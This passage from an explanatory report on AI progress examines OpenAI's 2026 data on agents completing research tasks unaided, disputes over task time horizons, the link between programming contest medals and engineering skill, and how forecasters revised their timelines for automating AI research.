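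A second report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), followed on 18 November with estimates of how often agents completed tasks by themselves.

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

So the intern usually can't finish a day's work unaided. This fits OpenAI's definition, which mentions human direction and sets no success rate, but the name sounds more impressive than the results.

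One advantage of the figures over benchmarks is that they describe work researchers wanted done. But researchers also chose which tasks to hand over, and OpenAI warns that changes in these choices may explain part of the improvement, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026). The rate would rise without any change in the agents if staff learned to keep the tasks agents couldn't do for themselves, though it would understate the agents' progress if staff began handing over harder tasks.

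AI agents' success depends heavily on the kind of work. The table combines figures from OpenAI, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, and a report by the Russian technology site iXBT, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Kind of work | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
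| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluating models | 29% |
| Writing code for running and serving finished models | 25% |

Agents did worst at building environments and writing code for inference (running finished models), and best at watching a run and answering questions. This is surprising if one expects contest skill to carry over, because the two weakest areas involve a lot of programming. But inference code also has to fit into a large existing system and run fast on many machines, so a correct algorithm isn't enough. The tasks may also differ in length, which could explain some of the gap. Checking on a training run could take a few minutes, while a change to inference code could take days.

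Despite these failure rates, OpenAI's researchers value the agents highly. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 researchers would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career human engineer using a model from 2024. OpenAI's "High" level for self-improvement also refers to a mid-career research engineer, but the poll result doesn't necessarily mean that agents have reached that level. A researcher can run many copies of an agent at any hour, which could make the agents more useful than a colleague who is better at every task. By mid-October, more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four at once, according to iXBT. The median researcher's agent use that month would have cost $2,400 a day at OpenAI's list prices.

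Most of the ideas still came from people. The people who worked on post-training and safety said humans came up with all the main ideas behind both GPT-6 Astra and its November successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. The exception was pretraining for the newer model, where one researcher credited OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, with key insights.

### Sixteen minutes or two hours?

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses OpenAI's task data to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what agents can do. He calculates that OpenAI's agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks that take a person about 16 minutes, even after raising the figure to allow for ambiguous requests and broken tools. From similar data that Google published with Gemini 4 Argon, he gets about nine minutes.

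Naam compares these horizons with the ones that the models' scores on capability indexes would predict, given the past relationship between such scores and METR's results. The predicted horizons are 33 times as long for OpenAI (roughly nine hours) and 41 times as long for Google (roughly six hours). METR times people who are new to the code, which explains part of the gap, but Naam thinks this accounts for a factor of ten at most. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict.

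A rough calculation from OpenAI's four success rates shows why the choice of 80% matters a great deal here. It treats the two groups of tasks as lasting 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints of their ranges, and applies METR's formula, in which the log-odds of success fall by a fixed amount each time task length doubles.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6 times |
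| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

The October value for 80% happens to match Naam's, although he made adjustments that this calculation leaves out. The 80% values are less reliable than the 50% values because they depend on extending a line from two points to much shorter tasks. The 50% horizon, which lies closer to the data, doubled about every five months, close to the pace of METR's benchmark. OpenAI's data support Naam's claim that real tasks are much harder than benchmark tasks of the same length, but they don't show that progress on real tasks is slow in general.

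Reliability on short tasks has hardly improved. AI systems presumably fail many of these for reasons unrelated to length, such as a request that only makes sense to someone who attended an earlier meeting.

Whether 50% or 80% is the better standard depends on how easily someone can check the result. If an agent completes a task 46% of the time, and the task would take a researcher three hours, the agent saves an average of 0.46 × 180, or about 83 minutes, minus the time spent checking. Delegating is well worth it if a test can check the result in 10 minutes, but it wastes time if the researcher has to read the code for an hour and a half. A mistake that gets past the check can waste much more time than the agent saved. TechRadar notes that work that looks finished can contain errors that take people a lot of effort to correct.

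OpenAI's overall pace of progress has also changed much less than its use of agents. According to iXBT, the company's models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version of Epoch AI's index. Epoch AI estimates that the leading models have gained 14 points a year since late 2024. The two indexes aren't identical, but the 17% difference is small compared with an 11-fold increase in the time agents spent working for each researcher. Anthropic's index shows much more acceleration, although Naam points out that part of its rise came from catching up with the leading models.

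### Did the medals come first?

The two skills improved together on tests. OpenAI went from the middle of the IOI field to the top 2% between the summers of 2024 and 2025. In the last six months of that period, the longest horizon in METR's revised estimates rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 214 minutes for GPT-5.

The gains in everyday work seem to have come later than the medals. Developers were slower with AI in early 2025, Karpathy still found agents unhelpful a month after the ICPC, and OpenAI's agents failed at most two-to-four-hour tasks throughout 2026. The lag may be shorter than it looks, because gains in engineering skill are harder to date than a medal. OpenAI's published record of real tasks begins in 2026, so nobody outside the company knows how its agents would have done on the same work in September 2025.

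Even a clear lag wouldn't show that contest skill caused engineering skill. Suppose better training raises both skills by one point a month, a gold medal takes 10 points, and useful engineering takes 14. The medal would come four months earlier even if practice on contest problems added nothing to engineering skill. Reinforcement learning could produce this pattern, because contest problems had automatic tests from the start and most engineering work did not.

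By 2026, AI agents that do research engineering may also have helped improve contest results. If agents sped up research at Anthropic and OpenAI, they helped build every later model, including the one that won at AtCoder in July.

Anthropic's models also make the medals look less like a necessary step. The company announced no gold medal at either contest in 2025, yet it built the models with the three longest horizons in METR's table above. But Claude may have trained on many contest problems, and Anthropic could have had a strong contest system that it never entered.

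## How did forecasters and researchers read the medals?

People had been forecasting an AI gold medal at the IOI for almost three years when OpenAI announced its score in August 2025, and most had expected it later. But the best-known forecasters of automated AI research seem to have given the medals little weight. Several pushed back their predicted dates for automation during 2025.

### Bets on a gold medal

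In September 2022, Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, opened the question *When will an AI win a Gold Medal in the International Olympiad* (2022). In December 2024, the median forecast was 25 February 2026, with a one-in-four chance of gold before 26 March 2025. Metaculus resolved the question as 3 February 2025, about a year before the median date.

That was six months before OpenAI's live entry. Under the rules, an AI system could attempt the most recent IOI's tasks after the contest, within the contestants' usual limits, instead of entering it. The qualifying result was apparently o3's gold-medal score on the 2024 tasks, which OpenAI published that February.

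Users of the website Manifold bet play money on questions like these, and the price of a bet serves as a probability. One question, *Will an AI win a gold medal on the IOI*, had a deadline of the end of 2024. The price was about 40% at one point after GPT-4 came out, although one trader cited GPT-4's failure to beat its predecessor on Codeforces problems as a reason for doubt. Another trader recalls buying at under 10% in November and early December 2024. Those who bet on gold lost by about five weeks.

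A second market, with a deadline a year later, resolved on 18 April 2025, just after a user pointed to OpenAI's paper and complained that nobody on Manifold seemed to have noticed it. Only 27 people had traded in this market, and 42 had made forecasts on Metaculus, so these odds are weak evidence of what experts thought. They do suggest that what little surprise there was came with o3. A forecaster who had read OpenAI's paper in February would have expected a gold-medal score in August.

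Forecasts for harder problems may also have been too low. No model solved any of the hard problems in the original tests of LiveCodeBench Pro. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel forecast a score of 14% on the hard problems for 2026, but GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, scored 33% on one problem set. That set may be easier than the others, so the result doesn't show that the panel was wrong about the whole benchmark.

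### A sign of general reasoning, or old news?

OpenAI says it did not train any model specifically for either contest. If that is right, the medals are a sign of general reasoning, and the same models might soon be able to reason through an engineering project. A commenter on jonathanirvings's post drew a similar conclusion, telling doubters that they would be even more surprised when AI took their jobs.

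Other competitive programmers disliked that comment, which ended up with 24 more downvotes than upvotes. They preferred one that called the ICPC result old news, since o3 had reached a rating of about 2700 the previous December. Another commenter offered to bet $100 that within a year an AI system would beat "tourist", one of the site's most famous contestants, in 3 of 10 top-division rounds, but nobody in the discussion accepted.

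It would probably have been a good bet, because ten months later OpenAI's system won the algorithm division at AtCoder. According to *Understanding AI*, the system solved five problems, including two that none of the 12 human finalists solved. The organisers gave OpenAI two "humanity surrenders" awards. *Understanding AI* said this was probably the last time people had a realistic chance of winning such a contest, but added that human programmers weren't obsolete yet.

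Before the 2025 mathematics olympiad, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* called medals "a fickle metric", because the score needed for gold depends only on how the human contestants do. People and AI systems find different problems hard. If a contest happens to include problems that are easy for AI and hard for students, an AI system can win gold without being better than it was the year before. Programming contests can include such problems too, and Problem C in Baku, which only the AI systems solved, was probably one.

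Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI-safety organisation Redwood Research, updated his forecasts on other evidence. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) appeared in August, the month of OpenAI's IOI announcement. In it, he cut his probability that AI could fully automate AI research and development by the start of 2029 from about 25% to about 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%.

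Greenblatt had thought there was a good case for very fast progress in 2025, especially on programming tasks that are easy to check. He would have counted an eight-hour time horizon by August as a sign of it, but GPT-5's was a little over two hours. He then gave a 25% chance that AI systems would complete month-long tasks 80% of the time by the start of 2028. From there, he expected it to take about two more years until AI could do all research engineering, and another 3 to 18 months until it could do the rest of AI research.

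Greenblatt made this argument before the ICPC finals and doesn't mention contests in it. One reader warned him against drawing too much from a single release, since OpenAI might have built GPT-5 to be cheap to run instead of as capable as possible. GPT-5, the model that had led him to lengthen his timelines, went on to solve 11 of the 12 problems at the finals in Baku. This doesn't show that he was wrong, because he was forecasting work that takes weeks or months, and a contest problem takes an afternoon at most.

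During 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also came to expect automation later than it had before. Its scenario *AI 2027* has AI taking over coding and then AI research during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that, on the measures in the scenario, real progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted. For example, the scenario had models reaching 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. The group found that AI was helping a lot with coding and less with other parts of AI research. It didn't mention the medals in its discussion of the year.

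### How far a medal should move a forecast

A result should change a forecast only as far as it is likelier in some possible futures than in others. Suppose that, at the start of 2025, a forecaster gives a 20% chance that AI will automate research engineering by the end of 2028. (All the probabilities in this example are invented.) She thinks an AI system has a 90% chance of winning a gold medal in 2025 if automation is that near, and a 70% chance if it isn't. After a medal, her forecast should be

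(0.20 × 0.90) / (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.70) = 0.18 / 0.74 ≈ 24%

The medal moves her by only four points because she thought it likely either way. Other evidence would move her more:

| What she learns | Chance if automation is near | Chance if it isn't | New forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system wins gold | 90% | 70% | 24% |
| No AI system wins gold | 10% | 30% | 8% |
| A model with no special contest training wins gold | 60% | 30% | 33% |
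| Agents finish most day-long engineering tasks unaided | 60% | 10% | 60% |

She would have learned more from a failure to win gold than from a win. If AI systems couldn't solve short, precisely stated problems with an automatic judge, they would hardly be close to running a research team's experiments.

Much of the disagreement about the medals is over whether to use the first row or the third. A forecaster who accepts OpenAI's account of its training has reason to use the third, since a model that wins without special preparation presumably has abilities it can use on other tasks. A forecaster who agrees with Sutskever that developers' ordinary training already includes a great many contest problems would stay near the first.

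The forecaster also has to avoid counting the same evidence more than once. If she treated o3's score on the 2024 tasks, the live IOI score and the ICPC result as three independent pieces of evidence, each as strong as the first row, she would end up at about 35%. But after o3's score, she should have been nearly certain that some system would win gold that year. Suppose she then put the chance of a live medal at 97% if automation is near and 93% if it isn't. A live medal would raise her estimate only from 24% to 25%.

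### What current forecasts rest on

The AI Futures Project forecasts when what it calls an Automated Coder will arrive. This is an AI good enough at coding that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The dates below are medians, so each forecaster thinks the milestone is as likely to come before the date as after it. The April update is the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which also gives the earlier dates. The August update is *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026).

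| Forecaster | Before April 2026 | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | November 2027 |
| Brendan Halstead | – | – | January 2029 |
| Eli Lifland | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 | January 2030 |

All three are very uncertain. In August, Lifland gave the Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving before June 2027 and a 10% chance of arriving after October 2070. Greenblatt's dates seem to have moved earlier too. A comment on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that appears to be his puts him close to Lifland, and another commenter replied that this looks earlier than his view at the start of 2025.

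In April, the forecasts relied mainly on METR's time horizons. Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates forward because horizons were growing faster than they had assumed. Kokotajlo had also been so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he cut his estimate of the horizon an Automated Coder would need, at 80% reliability, from three years to one. This change shows the weakness of the method, because nobody knows how long a horizon would be enough.

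By August, the group had added two other methods. One uses the revenue of the leading AI company, which has so far grown tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's capabilities index. The forecasters extend this trend to the revenue they expect a company with an Automated Coder to have. The other method, which they prefer, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies.

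An uplift of 1 means no speed-up, so the simplest version of the method assumes that the excess over 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's best guesses were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The excess then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

5 × log₂( 19 / 1 ) ≈ 21 months

and gives a date of May 2028. The full model allows for AI speeding up its own development, and Kokotajlo's final forecast is six months earlier.

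The projected date depends heavily on the starting uplift. METR's second developer trial suggested an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, although METR thought this was too low. The same calculation gives about May 2029 if it starts from 1.2. Anthropic's staff estimated their own uplift at 4 in the spring of 2026, which gives about September 2027. The doubling time is also uncertain because it comes from two Anthropic surveys, about seven months apart, that were summarized differently. The first figure, 1.25, was the median among 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding agent, while the second was a geometric mean.

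Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date. That agreement would be stronger evidence if different people had chosen the inputs. The AI Futures Project admits that its forecasters may have unconsciously picked values that confirmed what they already believed, though they tried to pick them before looking at the results.

None of the three methods uses contest results, so a medal could affect them only indirectly, for instance if the skills behind it also lengthened time horizons or brought in customers. Even a much more powerful general model may not change the forecast. When a reader asked in the comments on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* whether OpenAI's Astra had influenced the August dates, someone who was apparently one of the forecasters replied that it hadn't. The forecast already assumed that companies would release better systems every few months.

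METR's report on Anthropic did change the forecast. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from it that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast as in the past. Kokotajlo's August model, the most aggressive of the group's, had put the chance of such a speed-up by November at less than 4%. All the forecasters now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. It could presumably do without human coders too, so the two later August dates for an Automated Coder look too late.

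The November forecast depends heavily on METR's estimate. If the total acceleration were only 1.3, the bottom of METR's range, and AI accounted for 80% of it, AI's contribution would be about 1.2. That is within the 1.15 to 1.3 that Greenblatt had expected for the year, according to thezvi. The forecasters wrote the post in a hurry and warn that it may contain modelling errors, though they doubt these would change the conclusion. Their methods give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028.

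Contest skill may also have some influence here, although the medals are not among the inputs. If part of the acceleration that METR measured is in contest-like skills, a forecast based on that acceleration would put the automation of research too early.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, a response to the November forecast, thezvi expects somewhat slower progress. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He cites noise in past measurements and notes that small differences in an exponential trend's acceleration can greatly change when it reaches a given point. He also thinks some people are overreacting to METR's report after ignoring what Anthropic and OpenAI had been telling them for months.

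Arguments for much later dates have usually rested on something that contests don't measure. Dwarkesh Patel (2025) wrote in June, before the medals, that large companies weren't using language models to transform their work because it was hard to get normal, humanlike labour out of the models. He attributed this to a lack of continual learning, the ability to keep improving at a job by doing it. A gold medal couldn't have answered his objection, because a contestant works for only five hours at a time and isn't tested on improving at a job. Patel has since revised his forecast as well, and thezvi lists him among those who reconsidered after METR's report.
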